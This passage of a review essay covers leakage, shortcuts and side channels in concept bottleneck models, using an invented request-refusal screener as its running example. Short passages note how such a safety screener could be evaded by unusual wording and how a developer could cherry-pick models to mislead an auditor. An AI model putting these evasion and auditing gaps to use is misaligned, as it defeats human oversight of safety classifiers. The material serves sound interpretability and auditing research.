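CTL did better than the older measure on all eight datasets, and ICL did better on five. Parisini and colleagues call their scores "highly predictive" of behaviour under intervention, which is fair for most of the synthetic data. On the skin lesion data, the closest of these tasks to a high-stakes use, CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in S_int. Some of the correlation probably also comes from the choice of models, because their λ values ranged from 0.001 or 0.01 up to 1 or 10, and a low λ both increases leakage and makes interventions less effective. The correlation may be weaker among models with the same λ.

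S_int is also an imperfect standard for judging other measures, because a bad result is strong evidence of leakage but a good result doesn't rule it out. In the eight-request example, a head with a hidden layer could use the four different scores to get every request right. Given exact 0s and 1s, it would probably refuse everything that isn't fiction and answer everything that is, which is right for six of the eight. A new head trained on the true labels would also get six right, so S_int would be 0 even though CTL is 0.81. Raw accuracy would show the drop from eight to six, but an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the concept list is too short or the head misuses the scores.

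Schmalwasser and colleagues ran the test in the opposite direction. They kept the model's scores and replaced its head with the true rule that connects concepts to classes. They knew this rule because they used images of synthetic objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture, in 36 classes. One model had learned its concepts from labels that an object detector produced. It classified every object correctly with its own head but only 4% with the true rule, where guessing would give about 3%. The scores therefore contained everything needed to identify the object, but not in the form that the concept names suggest. Accuracy under the true rule also falls when the concepts are wrong, so a low result doesn't prove leakage.

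### Concept weight and training regime

In the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. Raising λ beyond about 10 often did harm. On the number table, only three of the five training runs at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50 exceeded 90% task accuracy, and on the coloured solids the leakage of soft models rose again. Models that used logits leaked more than models that used probabilities, even at the best λ. Hard models, which used independent training and rounded scores, had CTL and ICL close to zero on every dataset. The older measure was clearly above zero for these models, so it can't distinguish them from leaky ones.

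These experiments also confirm two causes of leakage from the previous section. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Making the true rule too complex for a linear head increased it in 7 of 9, and a high λ generally didn't compensate.

Hard models differ from joint ones in both training and rounding, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task gradient. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing so in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They trained an encoder to score the bird concepts in the CUB dataset, froze the scores, and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from them. With an encoder that computed each score from a small patch of the image and was trained on only the concept labels, the classifier was right 43% of the time. Adding the species loss to the encoder's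 training raised this to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

But an encoder that could see the whole image gave 72% without any species loss. Training on the majority-vote concept labels had already rewarded it for recognising the species. Replacing the encoder also changed other things, so its wider view may not explain the whole difference.

How much species information should the scores contain? Saralajew and colleagues estimated this from CUB's original annotations, in which one person marked the concepts visible in each image. The best classifier they trained on those true labels identified 37.5% of birds. They then trained a joint CBM on the same annotations and fitted a linear classifier to its scores:

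| Input to the classifier | Species accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept labels for each image | 37.5% |
| CBM's soft scores | 57.2% |
| CBM's scores after rounding | 52.1% |

The soft scores gave about 20 percentage points more than the annotations could, and most of that advantage remained after rounding. In this model, then, small differences between soft scores explain only about 5 points, and the rest comes from which concepts the model marks as present. Some of the rest may not be leakage, because the annotations contain mistakes and an encoder may detect a faint wing pattern that the annotator missed. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the middle of a plausible range, not as a ceiling.

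### Meaningless concepts as a control

Researchers can also use random concepts as a control, because any accuracy a model reaches with them can't come from the meaning of the concept names. This control needs no true concept labels, so researchers can apply it to almost any dataset.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how accurate such a model can be. They considered a frozen network with d activations and a linear classifier with weights w. If a layer of k random combinations of the activations replaces the concept layer, the best linear head on top can imitate the original classifier with an expected squared error of at most

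v × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

where v is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as k grows, and the error is zero once k reaches d.

To limit what random concepts can achieve, Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing models at the same *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. The table compares a random layer at an NEC of 5 with two methods that obtain concept labels automatically. Label-free CBM takes them from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues' own method, takes them from an object detector.

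| Dataset and frozen network | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With CLIP, the limit substantially lowered the accuracy of random concepts. But in the last row, the random layer beat label-free CBM by 15 points and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM. This is probably because the ResNet-18 already separates the species well, so even a few random combinations of its activations identify them.

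In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) then found that VLG-CBM's labels leak class information. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. A concept labeled as present only in images of one species is nearly a label for that species, whatever its name. When the researchers replaced the concepts with random words, the model was still nearly as accurate as an ordinary network on birds, using only one or two concepts per prediction. When they instead looked for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially.

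De Santis and colleagues also replaced NEC with the number of concepts that together account for 95% of the total contribution to a class's score, counted separately for each decision. They acknowledge that limiting this number doesn't eliminate leakage, because models with random words still do much better than chance.

Leakage also depends on the encoder's design. In many recent CBMs, both the step from activations to concepts and the step from concepts to output are linear, so the head can easily undo the concept step. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, report more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with such a model, whether its concepts were random strings or terms from Roman law. An ordinary classifier on the same network reached 91%. When they added a non-linear layer to the encoder, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about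 25 points. Accuracy was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the concept names mattered more but were not the only source of accuracy.

Arranging the concepts in a hierarchy also reduces the effect. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), an ordinary CBM reached 90% accuracy with 64 random concepts and a hierarchical model reached 75%.

The random control tests a design more than a particular trained model. If random concepts do nearly as well as real ones, high accuracy is no evidence that the real concepts mean anything. But the control can't show whether a model with real concepts uses them properly.

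### Missing labels, many dimensions and rare requests

The other measures all need true concept labels, and mistakes in those labels distort the results. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on CBMs and found that 72 used the bird dataset. Most CBM work on it uses majority-vote labels, which give each species a unique pattern of concepts. The true concepts then identify the species perfectly, so H(y | c) is zero and Makonnen and colleagues' formula would give zero leakage for any model. If the original annotations for each image are used instead, random mistakes make the true concepts look less informative than they are, which inflates the apparent leakage.

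Skirzyński and colleagues propose synthetic data with a known rule, such as drawings of robots whose type depends on their body parts. This solves the labelling problem for research on CBM designs, but it doesn't supply true labels for a safety concept such as *is fiction*, where careful people may disagree about whether a thin story counts.

Estimating mutual information becomes unreliable as the number of dimensions grows, so Parisini and colleagues don't compute CTL and ICL for the vectors in concept embedding models. Measuring one concept score at a time avoids this problem but misses information that appears only in combinations of scores. Comparing every pair takes far more computation as concepts are added, since 112 concepts make 6,216 pairs and 10,000 make about 50 million. No measure of the concept scores can detect information that reaches the output through a side channel.

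For safety, the most serious limitation is that every measure is an average over the available test data. If we remove the licence holder and the thin story from the eight requests, the true label predicts the output perfectly for the remaining six, and CTL falls from 0.81 to 0, even though the model and its scores haven't changed. Including a few such requests hardly helps. In a test set with 500 fiction requests to answer, 499 plain questions to refuse and one licence holder to answer, CTL can't exceed about 0.01, even if the score identifies the licence holder perfectly. An estimator could easily miss a value that small.

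A change in the data can also make the concept scores wrong without affecting classification accuracy. In one of Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiments, the encoder learned concepts such as "striped" from abstract patterns. Its concept accuracy was 98% on those patterns but 77% on the objects the model had to classify. The model still classified every object correctly because its head had learned from the objects. Applying the true rule for deriving classes from concepts to the same scores classified only 21% correctly.

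They trained a classifier, without concept labels, to tell the two sets of images apart. Its success correlated above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy from one set to the other, so it can serve as a warning sign. An auditor could use this method to compare a screener's training requests with the requests it receives in use, but would first have to collect some requests from use.

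## Can a concept be predicted accurately and still mean something else?

Suppose the training requests that name a weapon all came from a forum where people write short, blunt commands, while the harmless requests came from a help desk and are polite. An encoder can then learn to score *names a weapon* by tone. It gets every concept label right because the blunt requests in this data are exactly the ones that name a weapon. The leakage measures don't detect the problem either, since tone adds no information about the output once the true concept is known.

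The mistake shows up when the inputs change. A polite request for pistol-making instructions might score 0.1 for *names a weapon*, 0.9 for *asks for instructions* and 0.1 for *is fiction*. The total is 0.2 + 1.8 − 0.2 − 3 = −1.2, so the screener answers. A curt demand for a bread recipe might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, so the screener refuses it. This example is invented, but researchers have found the same kind of mismatch in image models.

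### Evidence from the wrong place

With images, we can check whether a concept's score depends on the right part of the input, because a bird's tail colour, for example, is visible only on the tail. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside that region don't change the concept's score.

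They began with simple drawings of one to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so knowing one did not help predict another. Every model reached 100% accuracy on both the concepts and the task. They then held one shape's pixels fixed and searched for the change elsewhere in the image that most shifted the model's score for that shape. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was at least 0.4 for every model and above 0.9 for encoders with seven layers.

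This is a harsh test, because the search can produce images that no user would ever submit. A milder one covers part of a real photograph. Raman and colleagues blacked out either the body part that a concept describes or a part that belongs to a different concept, and measured how far the score moved:

| Bird model | Concept's own part covered | Another part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
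| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

In all four models, the right body part mattered barely more than the wrong one. Raman and colleagues see promise in the last two designs, partly because those designs resisted the adversarial search better on the drawings. But on birds, a tail score that barely changes when the tail is removed can't depend much on the tail.

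The majority-vote labels explain much of this because they are the same for every bird of a species. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match what annotators saw in the individual images only 82% of the time, so an encoder that reported exactly what the annotators saw would get about 82% concept accuracy. The CBMs in the study got about 95%, which they could hardly do without inferring concepts from the species. Annotators' mistakes probably aren't the main reason the labels differ from the annotations, since agreement rose only to 84% on the annotations they were sure of.

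Saralajew and colleagues also checked which image patches their small-patch encoder, trained on concept labels alone, used to predict each concept. With majority-vote labels, the highest-scoring patch lay near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The encoder mostly used the head, which is very distinctive of the species, to score bodies, wings and tails. With labels for each image, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but they stayed low for tails (8%) and legs (4%).

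A manual correction then goes wrong because the user changes the tail score to match the tail, but the model's output layer has learned to treat that score as evidence about the species. Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions, so how much harm this does in practice is an open question. CBMs' concept predictions also failed to generalise to *SUB* (2025), a benchmark of 38,400 generated images of birds with attribute combinations absent from the training data. Large vision-language models had the same trouble to a lesser extent.

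Raman and colleagues prove that correlated concepts make such substitutions easy. Suppose s other concepts each hint at the one we want. Each hint applies to at least a share β of inputs and is wrong at most a share α of the time. If the hints occur independently, an encoder that uses nothing else can have an error as low as

α + (1 − β)^s

With ten hints that each apply to 30% of requests and are wrong 2% of the time, the error rate is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.048. So a screener could be more than 95% accurate on *names a weapon* without using the weapon's name.

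In their experiments, training data with more combinations of concepts made the scores less dependent on irrelevant features. For the screener, that would mean collecting polite requests about weapons and blunt requests about bread. An auditor can also run a text version of the masking test by replacing "pistol" with "loaf" without changing the tone; if the score stays high, it doesn't depend on the weapon.

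### Two sets of concepts with the same labels

Concept labels at least rule out meanings that disagree with them on the training data. Output labels rule out far fewer. Consider four requests, none of them fiction, and two ways for an encoder to fill in *names a weapon* and *asks for instructions*:

| Request | True concepts | Shortcut | Decision with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a pistol? | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Refuse |
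| When did people first use pistols? | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | Answer |
| How do I bake bread? | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | Answer |
| How was your day? | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Answer |

In the shortcut column, both scores mean "should be refused". The two columns produce the same decisions, but the shortcut has a lower loss when training on the refusal label. With the screener's weights, the totals are 1, −1, −1 and −3 for the true concepts and 1, −3, −3 and −3 for the shortcut. The average task loss is 0.25 nats for the true concepts and 0.11 for the shortcut, because the shortcut makes the model more confident in the correct answers.

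*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) studies such *reasoning shortcuts* with a task that asks whether two handwritten digits add up to an odd number. The concepts are the digits. A model can get every answer right by replacing each digit with 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are exactly 64 shortcuts if the designer fixes the head to the true rule, and about 100,000 if the model has to learn the head as well.

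They say that a model has the *intended semantics* if two things hold. Each learned concept must match exactly one true concept, apart from the order of the concepts and a reversible relabelling such as swapping 0 and 1. The head must then undo the relabelling and apply the true rule. They prove that training on output labels alone recovers this meaning under four conditions:

- The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
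- The true concepts determine the output.
- The head never gains confidence by spreading probability over two sets of concepts that lead to different outputs.
- No deterministic shortcut, meaning one that always turns the same true concepts into the same learned ones, fits the training data.

Any model that then fits the training data as well as possible has the intended semantics. The last condition is the hardest to meet. The screener does not meet it if trained on those four requests with refusal labels alone, because the shortcut column fits them.

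The experimental results match the theory. When the task was to give the sum of the two digits, which provably has no shortcuts, a CBM trained without concept labels learned the digits with an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd, the F1 score was 0.09 for the digits but 0.90 for the answers.

Concept labels fix the encoder's side of this problem but not the head's. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on pairs of digits but left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. They then tested it on familiar and omitted pairs:

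| Extra supervision | Answer F1, familiar pairs | Answer F1, omitted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True concepts fed to the head | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels for the encoder | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With concept labels alone, the head could learn a rule that worked only for combinations of concepts it had seen in training. A screener trained without any fictional requests about weapons would have the same problem, however well it recognised fiction and weapons separately.

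How strongly concept labels fix a concept's meaning in practice can depend on λ. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several joint CBMs from different random starting points and attached one model's encoder to another's head. On images of coloured shapes with five classes and λ = 0.01, accuracy was 99.6% with a model's own head but 20.5%, about chance, with another's, so the models had in effect learned different codes for the same concepts. At λ = 1, accuracy stayed at 100% after the swap. On the bird images, also at λ = 1, swapping lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

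The bird result is good evidence that the encoders agree with one another, but weaker evidence that they learned the named concepts. Encoders that all inferred tail colour from the species would also be interchangeable.

### A concept layer on a finished network

A developer who already has a trained network may prefer to leave it frozen and add a concept layer afterwards. The result is a post-hoc CBM. A projection π turns the network's activations f(x) into concept scores, and a new head computes the output from them. In the narrow sense that Schmalwasser and colleagues use, the projection is faithful if it minimises the expected concept loss

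E[L(π(f(x)), c)]

over the inputs of the actual task, where c stands for the true concepts. The output label appears nowhere in this definition, and in their tests on synthetic objects, all eight models classified at least 99% of objects correctly while their concept accuracy ranged from 56% to 100%.

Low leakage doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. The projection trained on abstract patterns had 77% concept accuracy but scored 0.005 on an information-theoretic measure of leakage, close to the 0.004 of a projection that was trained on the task's own images and made no concept errors.

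Developers often lack concept labels for the task's data and let another model supply them. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the number of wrong labels matters less than the pattern of the errors. Let c̃ be the automatic label, and suppose that the projection is linear and fits these labels as well as possible. The gradient of the true concept loss is then proportional to

E[(c̃ − c) × f(x)]

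for each concept and each activation. If it is zero, the projection is faithful. This happens when the automatic labels are right, and also when their errors are unrelated to the activations, because random errors cancel out over many examples. When the experimenters flipped a random 25% of the true labels, the trained projection still had 98% concept accuracy. With labels from CLIP, it had 56%.

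Random labelling errors, such as occasionally missing a weapon, would do the screener little harm. But if the labelling model marked blunt requests as naming a weapon, the harm would last, because those errors correlate with whichever activations respond to tone, and more data labelled the same way would not remove them.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using the strength of this correlation to rank labelling models, but their results give reason for caution. The object detector Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation of the three they compared, yet the model trained on its labels classified only 4% of objects correctly under the true rule.

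### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even when a model predicts concepts correctly, the data may not determine which of those predictions it should use. The *Rashomon set* is the set of models whose loss is within a small tolerance of a good reference model's. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched this set by training ten CBMs together on one frozen network, with a penalty for producing similar concept scores. Their tolerance corresponds to roughly 1.5 percentage points in both task and concept accuracy.

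They listed the ten most influential concepts in each of ten models and counted how many different concepts appeared across the lists. The count could range from 10, if all the lists were identical, to 100, if they had nothing in common. It was 63 on the bird images and 59 on a set of animal photographs. Ordinary retraining from different random starting points already gave 51 and 43, so the variety doesn't depend on the penalty. Of two models that predicted the relevant concepts correctly, one recognised beavers mainly by what they lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while the other relied on their small size and chewing teeth.

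These differences can affect how fairly a model treats people. Ten models had similar accuracy on photographs of faces, but the gap in how well each detected wavy hair in young people versus others ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the fairest model, since doing so doesn't reduce accuracy, but warn that developers could cherry-pick. For example, a company could train ten screening models and show the auditor the one with the most acceptable reasons.

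Concept scores can also differ between encoders on a single input, even when average accuracy is nearly the same. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez show a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, for which five encoders gave *grey legs* scores between 0.02 and 0.99, and the model then named the wrong species.

A screener that relies on the weapon's name and one that relies on the tone could belong to the same Rashomon set if the validation requests came from the forum and the help desk. Training several screeners and looking for requests where their *names a weapon* scores disagree might reveal the difference, but only if at least one of them had learned to use the name.

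## Why do designers let information past the concepts, and what does that cost?

In the cases described so far, most of the extra information reached the output by accident. Designers also let information past the concepts on purpose, because a model that computes its output from the named concepts alone is often less accurate than an ordinary network.

### When the concept list is too short

A concept list is complete for a task if I(Y; X | C), the information about the output that the concepts leave out, is zero. Havasi and colleagues expressed the degree of completeness as a ratio:

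completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

Completeness is the information the true concepts provide about the output, divided by the information the concepts and the input provide together. For the eight requests in the leakage example, the *is fiction* label provides 0.19 bits and the whole request provides 1 bit, so completeness is 0.19.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, measured what a short list costs. They cut the 112 bird concepts to about a quarter and the 85 concepts for a set of 50 animal species to about a tenth, choosing at random which to keep. They then compared task accuracy:

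| Model | Birds, full list | Birds, short list | Animals, full list | Animals, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Joint CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |

The joint CBM lost 14.5 points on birds and 11.2 on animals. The last two designs let information past the concepts, and neither lost much more than 2 points.

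Low accuracy can come from wrong concept predictions as well as from a short list. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gave a linear head the true values of the concepts on similar short lists. The head identified 85% of the birds, while a CBM with hard scores identified 48%. Most of the CBM's mistakes on birds therefore came from wrong concept predictions, which a longer list wouldn't fix. On the animals, the linear head identified 76%, the hard CBM 68% and an ordinary network 93%, so the list there was too short.

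Parisini and colleagues recommend a similar check before building a CBM: train several heads on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If only the linear head does badly, it is too simple. If more complex heads also do badly, the concept list is probably incomplete.

### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced each concept's single score with a vector, a list of numbers. For each concept, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the input x: v⁺(x) for "present" and v⁻(x) for "absent". From these it estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and the head receives a mixture:

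v = p × v⁺(x) + (1 − p) × v⁻(x)

The user sees p, but the head uses v. The concept loss applies only to p, so the vectors can also contain any other information that lowers the task loss.

Suppose the screener represents *is fiction* with two numbers, which the head weights by −2 and 3. For a novelist's request v⁺ is (1, 0), and for a thin story it is (1, 1). The other two concepts still have single scores of 0.9, and p is 1 for both requests. The totals are 3.6 − 3 − 2 = −1.4 for the novelist and 3.6 − 3 − 2 + 3 = 1.6 for the thin story. The screener correctly answers the first and refuses the second, but the user sees identical concept values for both. Neither rounding p nor having an auditor set it to 1 removes the difference, because the difference is inside v⁺. Either step would have erased the difference between scores of 0.99 and 0.95 in an ordinary CBM.

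Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs rely heavily on such information. Across models with different settings, task accuracy rose with the amount of information the vectors carried about the output but showed no relation to concept accuracy. A larger concept weight λ usually reduces leakage in ordinary CBMs, but in CEMs it made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others. The extra information stayed in the vectors that the head uses but no longer appeared in the probabilities that users see.

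Unlike ICL, the measure for vectors doesn't subtract the true correlation between concepts, because estimates for vectors and for single labels aren't comparable. So where concepts really do occur together, part of the increase may be legitimate.

CEMs usually respond well to interventions, partly because they are trained with them. For a random share of concepts, the trainer sets p to the true label. On two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found a side effect they call alignment leakage, in which the vector for a concept's correct state revealed more about the output than the vector for the wrong state. Correcting a concept then helps partly because it switches the head to the more informative vector. So in a CEM, even a large improvement after a correction is weak evidence that the head uses the concept as named.

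### A path around the concepts

The alternative is to leave the named scores alone and give the head a second input:

y = f(c, z), where c = g(x) and z = r(x)

The side channel, z, holds information that nobody labels. In a hybrid CBM, z is a set of unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores. Other designs add a separate score to the concept-based total, or use z to choose which rule the head applies. The language models of Madsen and colleagues also have unnamed concepts and a remainder.

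Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how much a model depends on z. They run the model once normally and once with z replaced by a value z₀ that is the same for every input, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs that get the same decision both times:

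SIS = share of inputs x for which f(c, z) and f(c, z₀) give the same decision

An SIS of 100% means that the side channel never changed a decision on the test data. They compared five designs:

| Model | Side channel | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | A vector | Neural network |
| Concept embedding model | Two vectors per concept | Neural network |
| Linear residual model | A vector | Linear |
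| Deep concept reasoner | A logic rule generated for each input | Applies the rule |
| Concept memory reasoner | A choice among learned logic rules | Applies the chosen rule |

One dataset had 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the models had to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive from attributes such as hair colour, which don't fully determine the answer. In the other, the models had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits themselves, so the concepts were enough to work out the sum. The experimenters rounded the concept scores and stopped the task gradient from passing through them, to prevent leakage in the scores themselves.

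Models trained only for accuracy had a low SIS, even those with neural-network heads on the digit task, where the concepts were sufficient and the head could have learned to add. A complete concept list therefore doesn't stop a head from using the side channel.

Relying on the side channel sometimes improved accuracy very little. On the photographs, the most accurate linear residual model reached 84.94%, and many of its largest weights for "young" were on unnamed numbers. The best model trained with a penalty on side-channel reliance reached 84.75%, and its large weights were on concepts such as grey hair.

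On the digit task, the three designs with readable heads were either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and inaccurate. A linear head can't compute a sum from separate yes-or-no digit concepts, so the side channel has to compute it. But the concept memory reasoner achieved nearly perfect accuracy and independence when Debot and Marra gave it a larger set of rules taken from a decision tree.

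SIS also detects a problem that the completeness ratio misses. Suppose z repeats information already in the concepts, and a linear head puts all its weight on z. Completeness is then 1, even though the concept scores have no effect on the output.

But a high SIS can be misleading for safety. Suppose the screener should refuse 1% of requests, and the side channel alone triggers every refusal. Without the side channel, the screener answers everything, so SIS is 99%. Debot and Marra adjusted the score for imbalance on the digit task. For safety, an auditor would need to compute the score separately for refusals. Small test sets also make the score less certain. With 1,000 inputs, the formula they use gives a margin of about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, not the 2 points their paper states.

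### Correcting concepts when there is a second path

A side channel can also make corrections ineffective, because fixing a concept score may not change the output if z already favors the wrong answer. Marcou and colleagues trained a model with 500 unnamed variables on the short bird list, and correcting its concepts barely changed its accuracy.

Their design, the residual stochastic CBM, lets a correction change the side channel too. It treats the logits of the concepts and of the unnamed variables as jointly Gaussian, so that each input has predicted means and covariances. For one concept and one unnamed variable, the update is

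new mean of z = old mean of z + (covariance of z and c / variance of c) × (corrected c − predicted c)

Suppose the screener predicts a logit of −2.2 for *is fiction* (a probability of 0.1), and the auditor corrects it to 2.9 (0.95). If the covariance is half the variance, the unnamed logit rises by about 2.6. The researchers also add a second task loss to training, computed with every concept set to its true value, so that the head learns to use corrected concepts.

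| Model | Birds, short list | Animals, short list |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |

These figures are for accuracy before any correction. After every concept was corrected, the new model classified over 90% of the birds correctly, compared with 85% for a linear head given only the true concepts. The extra loss was crucial for large side channels. With it, the model with 500 unnamed variables responded to corrections about as well as the one with 20. How much the Gaussian update helped is less clear, and Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the covariances may be too weak to move the unnamed variables much.

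The update also makes explanations harder to check. Editing one concept now changes unnamed variables by an amount that varies with the input. The head's weight on that concept therefore no longer predicts how far the output will move, although the agreement condition for causal faithfulness requires it to.

### A bypass without a side channel

Some models have no side channel and still let nearly everything past the concepts. In one common design, a frozen network produces activations h, a matrix A turns them into concept scores, and a matrix B turns those into class scores:

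class scores = B(Ah) = (BA)h

The product BA is a single matrix, so the whole model is an ordinary linear classifier on the original activations. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem, and it explains why their linear models did so well with Roman law terms as concepts. As with the random concepts described earlier, the bypass is complete if there are at least as many independent scores as activations, while a short list restricts the classifier more. Their list of relevant concepts for 100 ImageNet classes had 4,751 entries, and the ResNet-50 beneath it has 2,048 activations.

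As in the licence example, a causal check finds nothing wrong, and the failure is semantic.

Adding a non-linear layer to the encoder lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3%, even when the concepts were relevant. A non-linear encoder with enough hidden units can still behave like a linear one, so Tapli and colleagues overstate the layer's effect when they write that it forces predictions to pass through the concepts.

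### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept labels are expensive, and it is hard to predict every concept a future task will need. Automatically generated lists don't solve this, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. A developer who can't accept the loss of accuracy will probably choose an ordinary network, which has no named concepts, and a partial explanation is better than none.

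He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation splits into a part that an intervention changes and a remainder, and let R be all the remainders together. *Sufficiency* requires R to contain the information about Y that X provides and the concepts lack, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). *Localisation* requires the part that an intervention changes to contain the information about each concept that matters for the output. To encourage both, he adds a loss term, the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. Marcou and colleagues later adapted this term.

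His main example is the hybrid bird model mentioned earlier, which had 500 unnamed activations in addition to 22 named concepts. It was over 25 points more accurate than an independently trained CBM with the same named concepts, and it remained more accurate throughout the interventions. The two models predicted concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. For each species, the hybrid's head and the strict model's head shared an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the strict model.

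The leaky model therefore did about as well as the strict one, or better, on the usual measures of interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the evidence against leakage is often inconclusive, because critics rarely say which measurable kind of interpretability it harms. He accepts that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when the concept list is short, but the extra loss made the ones he tested respond again.

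This is a strong argument against treating every leak as a defect, but weaker evidence that the named concepts explain the hybrid's decisions. The five largest weights are a poor guide to the combined effect of 500 unnamed activations. The difference in accuracy also means the two models give different answers for at least a quarter of the birds. Since their concept predictions are about equally good, the unnamed activations probably account for most of those differences.

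Another of his experiments raises doubts about interventions as a test. He trained an ordinary network with the extra loss but no concept loss, and treated 22 of its neurons as concept scores. Setting those neurons to the true concept values improved the network's predictions, even though it had no bottleneck and the neurons matched the concepts with an AUC of only 81%. He thinks this suggests that the extra loss encourages localisation. But it also shows that a model can respond well to corrections while most of its computation bypasses the named variables.

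### What an auditor needs

Espinosa Zarlenga also says that even a strict model can't fully explain its predictions if the concept list is incomplete. This conflates explaining the model's prediction with explaining the correct answer, which an auditor needs to separate. An incomplete list can't fully explain the correct answer, but a head that receives only hard scores from an independently trained encoder still computes its decision from those scores alone, even if the decision is wrong.

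Parisini and colleagues illustrate the problem for auditors with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Its concepts include tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, a concept the biopsy report doesn't record. If the model learns to encode clues about spread in the grade score, a clinician can't properly check the recommendation. Correcting the grade is also unsafe, because it changes the hidden information about spread. They conclude that if the concepts are insufficient and no further labels are available, the task doesn't suit a concept-based model with that data.

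A separate side channel avoids part of this problem because the grade score can keep its meaning. The clinician could see that something unnamed affected the recommendation, but not what it was.

Leaked information can also make corrections less effective when inputs change, a problem Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. They added speckled noise to test images and corrected the concepts by hand. In an ordinary CBM, correcting every concept gives the head the same values for a clean image and a noisy one, so accuracy is the same for both. In a CEM, the head still receives vectors computed from the noisy image, and accuracy stayed well below its level on clean images even with every concept corrected.

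They propose that a model should, at minimum, be as accurate after a correction as the best classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. CEMs often failed this standard on noisy images. Information that bypasses the concepts has to survive a correction to make up for a short concept list, but the same information harms predictions when the input is unfamiliar.

Their alternative, MixCEM, reduces the input-dependent part when the model is unsure about a concept:

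v⁺ = a⁺ + (1 − H(p)) × r⁺(x)

Here a⁺ is the same vector for every input, r⁺(x) depends on the input, and H(p) is the uncertainty about the concept, from 0 to 1 bit. After corrections, MixCEM was up to 48 percentage points more accurate than a CEM on noisy images with the short animal list. It met the minimum standard except on one of six tasks and, briefly, on another.

This protection works only if unfamiliar inputs make the model uncertain. Someone trying to get past a screener might find an unusual wording that still gives the concept *is fiction* a probability of 0.99. H(p) is then 0.08, so 92% of the input-dependent vector reaches the head.

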